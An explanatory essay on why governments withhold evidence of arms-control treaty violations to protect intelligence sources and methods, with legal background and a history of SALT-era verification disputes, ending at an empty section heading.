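# Protecting Intelligence Sources and Methods as a Reason to Withhold Evidence of Treaty Violations

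## How evidence of a violation can expose the way it was obtained

Arms control treaties limit weapons that governments prefer to build in secret, so a government usually needs its intelligence services to find out whether a treaty partner is cheating. The evidence may come from an official inside the other country's weapons program, an intercepted radio signal, or a satellite whose capabilities are secret. Once the government publishes that evidence, the violator can use it to work out where it came from. Governments therefore often make the accusation but withhold much of the proof, citing the need to protect intelligence sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques that intelligence services use to obtain information.

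Outsiders have great difficulty checking whether a government is withholding evidence to protect its sources and methods. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that merely explaining why information must stay secret might help a foreign intelligence service. A government with a weak case can therefore give the same answer as one protecting a spy.

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call the choice of whether to reveal such evidence a disclosure dilemma. A state that reveals what it knows gains "incrimination benefits", since other states may punish the violator, or the violator may stop. It also faces "adaptation costs", because the violator and other observers can change their behavior in ways that hurt the state. Carnegie and Carson count a case as a dilemma only when both are present, because otherwise the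 state has either nothing to lose by disclosing or no reason to disclose.

### Spies, signals and sensors

A human source is a person with inside access who passes information to an intelligence service, such as an engineer at a missile plant or a clerk who files the test reports. A violator that suspects such a source exists will search for them, and a successful search ends in arrest, sometimes in execution. The service cannot easily replace the source, since it may have taken years to find someone with that access who was willing to talk.

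Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications, radar emissions or missile test signals. Test signals include telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, which a listener can use to estimate the missile's size and performance. A violator who discovers the interception can encrypt the signal or move the conversation to another channel, such as a buried cable or a courier. The listener may then also lose intelligence unrelated to the treaty, because the channel used to discuss a forbidden missile may also have carried news of troop movements.

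Technical sensors, such as cameras on satellites, seismometers that record underground explosions, and air filters that catch radioactive particles, observe or measure an activity from a distance. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given site at predictable times and can observe it for only a few minutes, so a site manager who knows the timetable can keep equipment under a roof until the satellite has passed. Every government knows that reconnaissance satellites exist, but how much detail they can capture and when they can observe a site are secret. A government that publishes its sharpest image reveals how much detail its satellites can capture.

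Arms control treaties call the satellites, listening posts and sensors a state uses to check compliance "national technical means". The term does not include spies.

Violators adapt to disclosures. Carnegie and Carson recount how Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, after which Serbian forces dug up the graves and scattered the remains. The disclosure damaged the case it was meant to support because the Serbian leaders could go after the evidence without having to defeat the drone. Carnegie and Carson point out that other governments learn from disclosures too. If a state publishes satellite photographs of one country's hidden nuclear site, a different country may put its own site underground.

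A violator can also adapt only so far once it learns how it was detected, though a government that withholds evidence to protect sources and methods may prefer not to emphasize this. The violator can change a cipher in a day, but it can't move a reactor or undo the excavation of a test tunnel, and some activities are too large to complete between satellite passes.

### How a published fact narrows the search

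Evidence usually endangers a human source by revealing a combination of details that few people know, rather than by naming the source. In a hypothetical case, a country is building a forbidden missile plant. Two hundred people know that the site exists. Thirty know the date on which production will start, but some of them are schedulers who work with a code name and don't know where the plant is. Only 12 people know both the site and the date, and one of them is a spy.

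Suppose the accusing government publishes only the location, leaving the violator's security service with 200 suspects, too many to follow without a huge operation. If the government also publishes the start date, the list falls to 12, few enough to follow routinely. Investigators can check the suspects' travel and bank accounts, or give each of them a slightly different false date and wait to see which one appears in a foreign statement.

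The circle of possible sources is the set of people and channels through which the violator thinks a disclosed fact could have leaked. The violator may list them wrongly. If two spies each supplied one fact, both could be outside the 12, and the security service might arrest an innocent person. If the fact came from an intercepted call, the security service may waste months investigating loyal staff, or it may change every telephone in the ministry and end the interception without knowing it had taken place.

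The accuser can also widen the circle of suspects. If a commercial satellite company has already photographed the plant, anyone could have found the site and only the start date points to an insider, so the circle grows from 12 people to the 30 who knew the date. Giving a vaguer date, such as "by the end of the year," widens the circle further, as does waiting, since more workers learn the schedule as the plant is built. Using material that anyone can obtain, such as the satellite photographs, to support a secret finding is called open-source confirmation. It protects a source by giving the violator another plausible explanation of how the accuser knew.

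*CIA v. Sims* shows how naming an institution can expose an individual source, though the case did not involve treaties. In 1977, two members of the public asked the CIA for the names of the researchers and institutions it had paid to study the control of human behavior under a program called MKULTRA. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers had taken part, or little more than two researchers per institution on average. The CIA named 59 institutions that agreed to be identified and withheld the names of the other 21 and all the researchers. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, reasoning that an observer who knew the field could often deduce a researcher's identity from the institution's name. The justices wrote that foreign intelligence services are expert at assembling "bits and pieces" of information that look harmless individually.

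The US government's classification rules reflect the same idea. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a link that no single item does.

### A rule of thumb for disclosure

Researchers have built formal models of this choice and tested them statistically, but a line of arithmetic is enough to show its structure. As an illustration, suppose that a government should disclose if

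q × B > p × L

Here q is the chance that disclosure changes the outcome, for example by making the violator stop, and B is the benefit if it does. The chance that the government loses the source is p, and L is the value of the reports the source would otherwise have sent. Suppose B is 100 and L is 60, in whatever units the government uses to compare them. A sanitized release is a version of the intelligence edited so that it does not show how the service obtained it.

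| Choice | q | q × B | p | p × L | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release | 0.20 | 20 | 0.50 | 30 | −10 |
| Sanitized release | 0.15 | 15 | 0.10 | 6 | +9 |

With these numbers, full release is worse than saying nothing, and releasing an edited version is better than either. Compared with full release, editing lowers the expected benefit by 5 points and the expected loss by 24. So even when releasing all the evidence would do more harm than good, a government can be wrong to stay silent.

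The result depends on guesses. Full release would be worthwhile if the chance of losing the source fell below one in three, or if the stakes rose above 150. The sanitized release works only if people still believe it. Carnegie and Carson warn that cutting out the sensitive parts can destroy much of a disclosure's value, because everyone knows that states have reasons to lie. If heavy editing lowered q from 0.15 to 0.05, the benefit would be 5 and the loss 6, so silence would again be the better choice.

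L is the hardest number to estimate. It should include the people who never come forward because they saw what happened to someone else. Allen Dulles, later the CIA's director, told Congress in 1947 that even Americans who freely supply information "close up like a clam" unless they trust the government to keep it secure, and the Supreme Court repeated the phrase in *Sims*. After President Trump said in July 2026 that his acting intelligence chief could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official told Defense One that the remark alone might lead a would-be source to go to the British instead (*Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, 2026). Nobody can count the people who stay away, so this part of L is especially easy to exaggerate or forget. In the example, the sanitized release is no longer worthwhile once L passes 150.

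L measures only lost reports, so the calculation also leaves out the danger to a spy's life, which many officials would put first. A government that promised to protect a spy may refuse to publish the evidence even when the calculation favors publishing.

### Between silence and full proof

Governments have several courses between saying nothing and showing everything, and the right one depends heavily on who has to be convinced.

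The violator needs the least evidence, because it already knows what it did. If the accusing government protests privately, through confidential channels, one exact detail may be enough to show the violator that denial is pointless. The violator can then back down without public humiliation, and other countries learn nothing about how to hide. But the protest also gives the detail to the security service best placed to trace it. Mentioning both the site and the start date cuts the list of possible sources to 12 whether the accusation is private or public, so diplomats have to be less specific in private too.

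Allies want to judge the evidence for themselves, so their analysts will ask to see the photograph or transcript, or at least to question people who have seen it, and to compare it with what their own services collected. A confidential briefing makes that possible, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the intelligence. If a third country's service supplied the intelligence, the accuser may need that service's permission to share it, and passing it on without permission risks the relationship. Under Executive Order 13526, American officials must also presume that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information damages national security.

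The public cannot do this checking. With a vague charge, which states the conclusion publicly but gives little or no evidence, people have to take the accuser's word, and the violator can flatly deny it. A vague charge protects the source fairly well, but if only 12 people knew about the violation, the accusation alone narrows the search to those 12. A sanitized release gives the public more evidence. The government might show a drawing in place of the satellite photograph, or give the substance of a conversation without quoting it. Skeptics will still ask who made the drawing, so the most persuasive addition is usually open-source confirmation, which they can examine without trusting any government.

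International inspectors need leads more than proof. According to Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go to the site and confirm or disprove the allegation. If a tip tells them which building to visit and what equipment to look for, inspectors can gather and publish their own evidence without revealing the tip. Acton considers this sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements, but risky for both the agencies and the inspectors.

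Inspectors can accept secret intelligence from governments only if they can protect it. Carnegie and Carson use the term confidentiality system for an international body's rules and facilities for receiving information and keeping it secret. They credit such a system at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia with leading the United States to share intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader. A confidentiality system lets governments share evidence without making it public, but it is not entirely fair, because governments still choose which secrets to hand over and so influence who comes under scrutiny.

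### The American legal duty

American officials who cite the need to protect sources and methods are invoking a statutory duty. The National Security Act of 1947 made the head of the CIA responsible for protecting sources and methods from "unauthorized disclosure". That duty now belongs to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all US intelligence agencies. In 2022 Congress also required the director to establish and enforce policies for protecting them, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. Under the same part of the Code, the director must require agencies to prepare sanitized reports, with source information removed, so that they can circulate unclassified or at the lowest possible classification, as far as practicable.

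In *Sims* the Supreme Court read the duty broadly. It rejected a lower court's rule that protected only sources whose information the CIA could not reasonably have expected to get without promising secrecy, and extended protection to anyone who provides, or is engaged to provide, information the agency needs for its foreign intelligence work. It also told judges to give the director's decisions "great deference". But the statute guards only against "unauthorized" disclosure, so the government can publish when it chooses, and the Court noted that it may release information deliberately to "send a message" to allies or adversaries. When an official tells an ally or a reporter that the law forbids showing the evidence, the government has in fact chosen to withhold it.

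According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), the agency that classified the information can declassify it. The Director of National Intelligence may also do so after consulting the head of that agency, and the President has constitutional authority to declassify anything from the executive branch. Trump's remark alarmed former officials because, they told Defense One, the acting director, Bill Pulte, might skip that consultation. Pulte's tenure was short. Scripps News, in *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence* (2026), reported the arrival of a permanent director on July 28.

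Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and it tells them to declassify in exceptional cases where the public interest outweighs the damage from disclosure. Enforcement is weak because the agency that holds the secret weighs these interests at its own discretion, and the public-interest provision gives outsiders no right to challenge the result in court. Lauren Harper argues in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that administrations of both parties have exploited the classification system's failures.

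Congress can disclose classified information that the executive is reluctant to release. The intelligence committee of either chamber may vote to disclose such information it holds if it finds that disclosure serves the public interest. The President then has five days to object in writing, and if he does, the dispute can go to the full Senate or House.

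## Secret satellites and the strategic arms talks, 1962 to 1979

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first two agreements to limit their nuclear missiles, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. No inspectors would visit missile bases, so each country had to count the other's missiles with its own satellites and listening posts. American officials defending the agreements could not say in public that the U.S. satellites existed until 1978.

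### Why the United States hid its satellites

In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the United States stopped flying over Soviet territory. That August the CIA recovered a capsule of film from a satellite called CORONA. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson 2007) reports that this one-day mission produced more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights had. The CIA passed CORONA off as part of a scientific program.

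President Kennedy worried that the Soviets would try to shoot down the satellites, as they had the U-2, and that openly admitting to spying would provoke them to do so. His administration stopped discussing even the Air Force satellites that officials had already talked about in public. In March 1962 the Defense Department classified the details of all military space programs as Secret or higher. Officials reasoned that if they hid only the reconnaissance launches, the secrecy would show which launches those were.

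The secrecy policy did little to hide the satellites from the Soviets, who could watch them pass overhead and read about them in the American press. By 1964 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was making remarks about them. The policy's purpose was mostly diplomatic. If Washington did not openly challenge him, a Soviet leader could leave the satellites alone without looking weak.

Some insiders thought the secrecy was a mistake. Richard Leghorn, whose company developed CORONA's camera, argued in 1959 that it put the satellites in the worst possible light by making them look like espionage. In 1961 a State Department official proposed showing Soviet officials some intelligence, including a sample of CORONA's photography. A CIA security chief answered that this would do "grievous damage", but Richelson points out that the chief's only evidence was the effort the government had already made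 to keep the program secret.

The secrecy also made the photographs harder to use. In January 1962 a Defense Department representative complained that the organizations that were to interpret pictures from a new CORONA camera could not get information about the camera. He thought national security had already suffered for the sake of "a very questionable security requirement."

### "National technical means" in SALT I

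Soviet protests about space espionage faded once the Soviet Union was flying its own reconnaissance satellites. By 1972 both the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites to protect. SALT I consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against ballistic missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

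Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on the negotiations, told senators at a secret hearing in September 1979 that American planners had turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 because satellites and other national technical means could monitor launchers more easily. Silos take a long time to dig and stay in place, while missiles can be stored in warehouses. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the hearing record six weeks later as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), with the sensitive passages cut.

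Both agreements barred each country from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification and from using "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification by those means. They allowed existing construction and overhaul practices to continue, which left room to argue about what counted as deliberate.

The negotiators left "national technical means" undefined, so the United States did not have to admit that it had reconnaissance satellites to obtain a Soviet promise not to attack them. The promise removed much of the reason for the secrecy, because attacking a satellite would now break a treaty.

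The Nixon administration considered dropping the secrecy in June 1972, when it had to convince Congress that it could catch Soviet cheating. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger that the satellites were "widely known" and that admitting to them would make the administration's assurances credible. Richelson's *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (2007) includes the exchange.

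A paper in the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that ran the satellites, set out the case against officially admitting that they existed. According to the paper, an admission would not help ratification, because everyone concerned already knew or assumed that the satellites existed. But it might force the Soviets or other countries to react, and it would weaken other security rules. Kissinger decided against an announcement.

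William Colby, the CIA director, wrote in 1974 that officials asked in public about verification had to either break the security rules or appear unresponsive. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger replied that the government had little to gain from declassification and much to lose. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, asked President Ford in 1976 to declassify the existence of the satellites without announcing it, but that effort failed too.

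### Carter's admission

By 1978 the Carter administration was finishing SALT II, a more detailed treaty covering missiles, bombers and multiple warheads, and it expected a hard fight in the Senate. Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, wrote that members of the public "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating." Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pressed hardest to declassify the fact that the United States operated photographic reconnaissance satellites. Carter approved the declassification on September 21 and acknowledged the satellites on October 1 in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center.

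Carter's admission that the United States used photographic reconnaissance satellites was narrow. A staff memo, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978), warned that the office's existence was still secret and that the other security rules still applied. Carter released no photographs, although some officials had argued that an admission without pictures would persuade nobody. The government did not admit until 1996 that it also collected signals intelligence from space.

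A State Department assessment two weeks after the speech found that the consequences opponents had feared had not followed. The announcement also brought little benefit. In November a CIA official noted that the agency had correctly predicted that it would not relieve public worry about SALT. The announcement confirmed that the satellites existed but disclosed nothing they had photographed, so it did almost no harm and changed few skeptics' minds.

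### The Standing Consultative Commission

Under the ABM Treaty the two countries also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could question the other's compliance. It first met in Geneva in 1973 and then at least twice a year. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They spent most of their time on practical matters, such as the procedures for dismantling old launchers.

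The commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal, the first American commissioner, said the negotiators had made clear that this rule did not let either commissioner veto a US government decision to publish. By 1979 nobody had tested that.

Privacy made it easier for the accused side to back down. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner by 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to such language in public. The Soviets also wanted the two sides to look equally at fault. Buchheim said they made sure that complaints against the United States took up about half the time the commission spent on compliance.

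In July 1979 the State Department published an account of 14 questions that the two countries had raised with each other. This table lists most of the important ones.

| Raised by | Activity in question | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New silos of an unusual design, first seen in 1973 | The Soviets called them launch control posts. The United States came to agree and closed the matter in 1977. |
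| United States | An air defense radar that seemed to track ballistic missiles, 1973–74 | The Soviets denied any forbidden testing. The activity stopped soon after the protest. |
| United States | The SS-19, a much larger "light" missile | The two sides moved the question to the SALT II talks, which set a size limit. |
| United States | 41 old launchers that the Soviets failed to dismantle on time, 1976 | The Soviets admitted the delay and agreed to hold back new missile submarines until they caught up. |
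| United States | A large net over a test silo, 1977 | The Soviets denied that the agreement applied, then removed the net. |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over Minuteman missile silos | The United States cut their size by almost half, then stopped using them in May 1979. |
| Soviet Union | 177 retired Atlas and Titan I launchers | The United States gave details of their condition. Discussion ended in 1975. |
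| Soviet Union | Dismantling of an unfinished ABM site in Montana | The United States showed photographs from before and after. |

The SA-5 radar case is the best example of a private protest that did not expose its source. In 1973 and 1974 the United States noticed that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 antiaircraft system seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles as they descended toward a test range. The ABM Treaty barred both countries from testing air defense equipment "in an ABM mode" because such tests could let a country gradually turn its antiaircraft network into a nationwide missile defense.

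The activity was ambiguous, though. Test ranges also use radars to track missiles for safety and measurement, and the United States had declared in April 1972 that it would not object to such uses. The Soviets cited that exemption in their defense. The radar activity stopped soon afterward.

Graybeal cited this as proof that the commission could settle sensitive questions without revealing sources and methods. Officials considered the danger to sources before deciding how to word a complaint, and a senior intelligence officer traveled with the delegation to advise on it. The State Department wrote in its published account only that the United States had "observed" the activity, so a reader cannot tell whether the information came from a satellite, a radar or an intercepted signal. The Soviets learned that the United States was watching the test range, which they must have assumed already.

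The Soviets may have stopped the activity because of the protest, or because they had finished collecting the data they wanted. The State Department said that it was still watching for a resumption, and that it had not seen the extensive, visible changes an SA-5 system would need to stop ballistic missiles.

Graybeal said he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising a compliance question and defending its position. If American security were at stake, he added, the government could always do what it did in the Cuban missile crisis and "lay the pictures on the table." His claim covers only complaints made to the Soviets, so it does not mean that the public could see the evidence.

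### What the public could not check

Critics thought the commission was too lenient with the Soviets. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, examined an earlier version of the State Department's account. The department had acknowledged "minor procedural discrepancies" at some dismantled launch sites. Heritage thought these suggested that the Soviets would take small advantages wherever they believed American surveillance had relaxed.

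The dispute over dismantling also involved a secret about the limits of American intelligence. Once the Soviets had more than 740 missile launchers on submarines, they had to begin dismantling an older launcher for each additional one. In 1975 American analysts expected the Soviets to report that they were six over the limit. The Soviets reported 23, and the analysts concluded that the Soviet number was correct. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that this was not a violation, because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 launchers.

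If the United States had published its estimate first, the Soviets would have learned that American analysts could be unsure whether a new submarine had gone to sea. Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating. He warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out "how successful or unsuccessful our intelligence has been." Despite the precautions in Geneva, both numbers leaked in Washington. In September 1979 the columnist Jack Anderson printed them, citing CIA documents, and accused the Soviets of lying about when they had finished the dismantling.

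Senator Edmund Muskie complained that specific charges of this kind got only general answers. "The public is left hanging," he said, adding that people were more inclined to believe a specific charge than a general defense. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, asked the administration to edit the hearing transcript so that senators could use it in the treaty debate. The released transcript has "[Deleted]" in dozens of places, including just after Graybeal says that the United States had good reasons for its delay in raising the SA-5 question.

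The State Department's report was also sanitized, and the department sometimes told the public more than it had told the Soviets. The report discussed a charge that the Soviets had used something like lasers to blind American satellites in 1975, which the United States never raised in Geneva. Analysts had concluded that the satellites were seeing large fires from broken gas pipelines. The department could clear the Soviets without describing the satellites' sensors, although a close reader would learn that the satellites had detected the fires.

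The Soviets objected to this openness. They had complained of press leaks before the special session of early 1975, when the United States first raised compliance questions, and in March 1978 they protested the first published version of the compliance report. The United States answered that it had to keep its public informed, and it still published the July 1979 edition. So it was willing to annoy the Soviets when it needed votes in the Senate.

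### The SALT "hold"

Some American officials also had trouble seeing the evidence. In 1975 a House committee led by Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, was investigating the intelligence agencies. *The CIA's Constitutional Crisis* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2017) describes how Kissinger, by then secretary of state, urged President Ford to refuse the committee's requests for documents. Late that year the committee's investigators found papers about a "hold" on intelligence concerning Soviet compliance with SALT.

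Several of these papers survive as attachments to a December 1975 memo by two of Ford's aides (Marsh and Hyland, 1975). The earliest are notes that Ed Proctor, a senior CIA official, wrote in October 1972. An interagency group that monitored SALT had met to discuss limiting the circulation of its reports, and Proctor told the members to hold their information until the CIA director had heard from Kissinger.

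Ray Cline, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, objected that he had to keep Secretary of State William Rogers informed. Vice Admiral Vincent de Poix, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said he was in a similar position.

The next day Proctor reported these objections to the CIA director, Richard Helms. Helms answered that the group should keep material inside the building until it was ready for word to spread "all over town." Cline had also asked for an alert whenever the CIA was holding something related to SALT. Helms told Proctor not to respond.

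The hold was real and could apply to departments that shared responsibility for the agreements. Kissinger decided what circulated, and a November 1974 list of SALT items needing his action suggests that he was still deciding two years later. But nothing in these papers shows that he concealed a proven violation. Helms's stated reason was that the information would spread too early, and nobody in the notes argued that Cline or de Poix would endanger a source.

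It is also unclear how long reports were held. In a letter to the committee, the CIA said that the item of most interest to the committee's investigator was a held report about Soviet silos, and that the agency had sent it to the appropriate readers in August 1973. These were probably the oddly designed silos that the United States raised in Geneva in 1975, in which case the hold cannot explain most of the delay. Graybeal gave another reason for such delays, which was that a country could embarrass itself by making an accusation before it had the facts straight.

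Marsh and Hyland did not deny that the hold had existed. They warned that the documents the investigators had selected gave a one-sided picture, and that a reader without background could draw conclusions "very adverse" to the administration. They wanted to brief congressional leaders privately and publish a broader statement on verification. That December, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the Navy, publicly accused Kissinger before the committee of keeping evidence of Soviet violations from the president. Kissinger denied it.

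### The car telephone intercepts

A more serious charge appeared in 1984, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the hold. *Kissinger Allegedly Withheld Soviet Plan to Violate SALT I* (Andrews, 1984), an article in the *Washington Times*, reported that American intelligence had intercepted calls on Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's limousine telephone in May 1972, as the talks were ending. According to unnamed sources, Brezhnev and a weapons expert had discussed a large new missile, the SS-19, and a loophole in the agreements that would allow it. The sources said that Kissinger knew about the conversation beforehand and kept it from other officials, apparently because he feared that Congress would reject the agreements.

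Jack Anderson had already described the interception of Soviet leaders' car telephones in a 1971 newspaper column. If the 1984 story is right, Brezhnev was still discussing missiles on a car telephone in the spring of 1972, so the publicity had not entirely cut off this source.

Two officials supported parts of the story on the record. Zumwalt told a Senate subcommittee that the government had held information confirming a coming violation and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, including him, did not know of it. He learned of it only after he retired in 1974 and would say only that someone at "the White House level" had withheld it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that secret intelligence showed a deliberate Soviet intention to violate SALT I, but he did not describe the intelligence or say when it became known.

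Kissinger's spokesman called the charge "a malicious untruth." Kissinger said he did not comment on intercepts and called it a disgrace that anyone could make such accusations 12 years later. Refusing to discuss intercepts was normal practice for a former official, but it left outsiders with no transcript against which to check the accusation and the denial.

Even a genuine transcript might not have shown a plan to break the agreement. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on a definition of "heavy." On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would consider any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one to be heavy. The Soviets had openly refused to accept that definition. According to the Heritage Foundation, the SS-11,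 the largest light missile of the time, had a volume of 69 cubic meters, and the SS-19 had a volume of about 100.

The State Department concluded that the SS-19 went against the American statement but did not violate the agreement. Graybeal also told the senators that a conversation between advisers during the talks had given the Americans good reason to expect larger missiles. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the negotiators did not know about the missile. An intercept could, however, have changed the vote in Congress. Zumwalt believed that the agreement would have been much less likely to win approval if Congress had known.

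### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

SALT II contained limits that could not be checked with satellite photographs. The treaty allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of light long-range missile. Among other criteria, a missile counted as a new type if its throw-weight (roughly the payload it can carry) differed from an existing missile's by more than 5 percent. The United States used 3,600 kilograms as the maximum throw-weight for its own new light missile, and 5 percent of that is only 180 kilograms.

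Analysts could estimate such weights from telemetry. Leaving gravity aside, a missile's acceleration equals the force of its engine divided by the mass it is pushing. Suppose telemetry from late in a missile's flight shows an engine force of 100,000 newtons and an acceleration of 25 meters per second squared. The engine must then be pushing 4,000 kilograms. If the other side encrypts the force measurements and analysts can estimate the force only to within 10 percent, their estimate of the mass could be wrong by 400 kilograms in either direction. That is more than twice the change that the treaty allowed on a 3,600-kilogram payload.

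The Soviets had already begun to encrypt some of their telemetry. Heritage described a charge that they had done so in tests of the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. It added that the United States later decoded the signals and that analysts then came to believe the missile had carried about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel might give the SS-20 intercontinental range. The claim supported the charge against the Soviets, but if it was true, publishing it also revealed to them that their encryption had failed.

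SALT I forbade encrypting telemetry only if it impeded verification, and the State Department held that Soviet encryption had not done so. The United States wanted an explicit rule in SALT II. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979 allowed each side to encrypt telemetry in general but barred deliberately denying telemetry, by encryption or otherwise, when this impeded verification of the treaty.

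The obvious alternative was to list the measurements that both sides had to leave readable. Suppose a missile broadcasts 50 measurements and the United States needs 12. Listing the 12 would tell Soviet engineers which signals mattered most and suggest that American equipment could pick them up. The Soviets could legally encrypt the other 38, including any that American analysts found useful for purposes other than the treaty. If the list left out something that an analyst would obviously need, the Soviets might conclude that the United States was getting it some other way.

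Graybeal defended the vaguer wording for this reason, telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had been "smart" not to define deliberate concealment too precisely or to specify which telemetry channels it needed. He also thought that vague wording would make it easier to challenge future Soviet behavior, since the Soviets could design around a precise rule.

One objection is that vague wording only postpones the problem. If the Soviets encrypted data from a test and the United States complained, the Soviets could reply that the encryption had not impeded verification. To win the argument, American officials would have to explain which measurement they had lost and why they needed it. An explanation detailed enough to be convincing would give away the list they had kept out of the treaty, and anything less would leave the charge vague.

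Graybeal called telemetry one of the most sensitive and dangerous subjects that the commission would face under SALT II, and warned of a "slippery slope" toward revealing which channels the United States knew about and needed. He was probably right that the wording was better than a list, because a government can choose when to complain and how much to say, while a list would have revealed that knowledge to the Soviets on the first day. But the wording left the United States with a rule that would be very hard to enforce in public.

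### Iran and the spies

After the Iranian revolution of early 1979, as the treaty was nearing completion, the United States had to give up its listening posts in northern Iran, which had been well placed to follow missiles from the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Losing them reduced its ability to intercept telemetry and made a detailed complaint about encryption even riskier. If American officials protested that they could no longer read some measurement from the early part of a flight, the Soviets could work out how far the United States had replaced the Iranian posts.

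The loss worried Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, enough that he at first withheld his support for the treaty. He testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979) that in Vienna and Moscow he could not be sure the United States could verify it, because the necessary briefing was one that "you cannot get in the field." After he heard that briefing in Washington, he told the senators that the Soviets could not commit a violation large enough to affect the strategic balance without being caught. His change of mind shows how much the secret evidence could matter to someone who was allowed to see it, but the public had to rely on his word.

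The Soviets were also buying American satellite secrets. Christopher Boyce worked for TRW, a California company that built satellites for the CIA, and his friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold company documents to Soviet intelligence officers in Mexico City. Courts convicted both men in 1977. The documents included information about satellites that intercepted signals, including missile telemetry, so Soviet engineers had reason to encrypt the telemetry from their tests regardless of what American diplomats said in Geneva.

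In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the Soviets the manual for the KH-11, the newest American photographic satellite. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, warned that Carter's announcement, which would declassify the existence of photographic satellites just before Kampiles's trial, could harm the prosecution. The Justice Department did not share his concern.

Turner's worry shows the government's awkward position. It was prosecuting a man for giving the Soviets a satellite's manual while its own rules still barred officials from telling Americans that such satellites existed. Carter's announcement only partly resolved this. The KH-11 could transmit pictures in near real time instead of dropping film back to Earth, and the government did not declassify that ability until June 1987, nine years after Kampiles sold the manual.

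## Public accusations on partial evidence in the 1980s

The Senate never ratified SALT II, but the United States and the Soviet Union both chose to observe it. Ronald Reagan continued to do so after becoming president in 1981, though he trusted the Soviets less than Carter had. In late 1982 the Soviets encrypted 95 percent of the telemetry from a missile test. American analysts thought that encrypting more than 70 percent kept them from checking compliance. These figures come from *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a classified history that Thomas Johnson completed in 1999 for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

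### The noncompliance reports

In 1982 Reagan set up a senior group to examine Soviet compliance, and Congress later asked him for a report. He sent it on January 23, 1984, and wrote in his covering message that the administration had found "violations and probable violations" in the seven issues it had examined (Reagan Library, 1984). He also mentioned "numerous diplomatic exchanges" with the Soviet Union, so the private protests had continued. The Standing Consultative Commission still met in Geneva, but the government now published its findings whether or not the two sides had settled the matter there.

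In October 1984 Reagan forwarded to Congress an independent advisory committee's study of Soviet behavior since 1958, and in February and December 1985 he sent new reports from the administration. Congress wanted both classified and unclassified versions, according to his messages in the Reagan Library (1985).

Reagan later claimed in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that these reports had documented Soviet violations "in detail," but much of the detail was in the classified versions. Reagan (1985) told congressional leaders, in a letter sent with the December 1985 report, that the "detailed classified report" would do the most to improve their understanding, and he offered them secret briefings.

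American officials made nine public charges against the Soviet Union that December. They included building the SS-25 missile, testing nuclear weapons above the agreed size and doing research on chemical and toxin weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed them all as propaganda. Readers could tell from the word "probable" how confident American officials were, but not what evidence that confidence was based on.

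Seven weeks later Gertz (1986), in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, reported that the secret version listed a tenth major violation and described the Soviet efforts more fully. A government can have a good reason to withhold an entire charge, since even a vague one can help narrow down the possible sources. It might also do so because the evidence was weak. Without the leak, readers of the public report would not have known that anything was missing.

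### Drawings and the Morison trial

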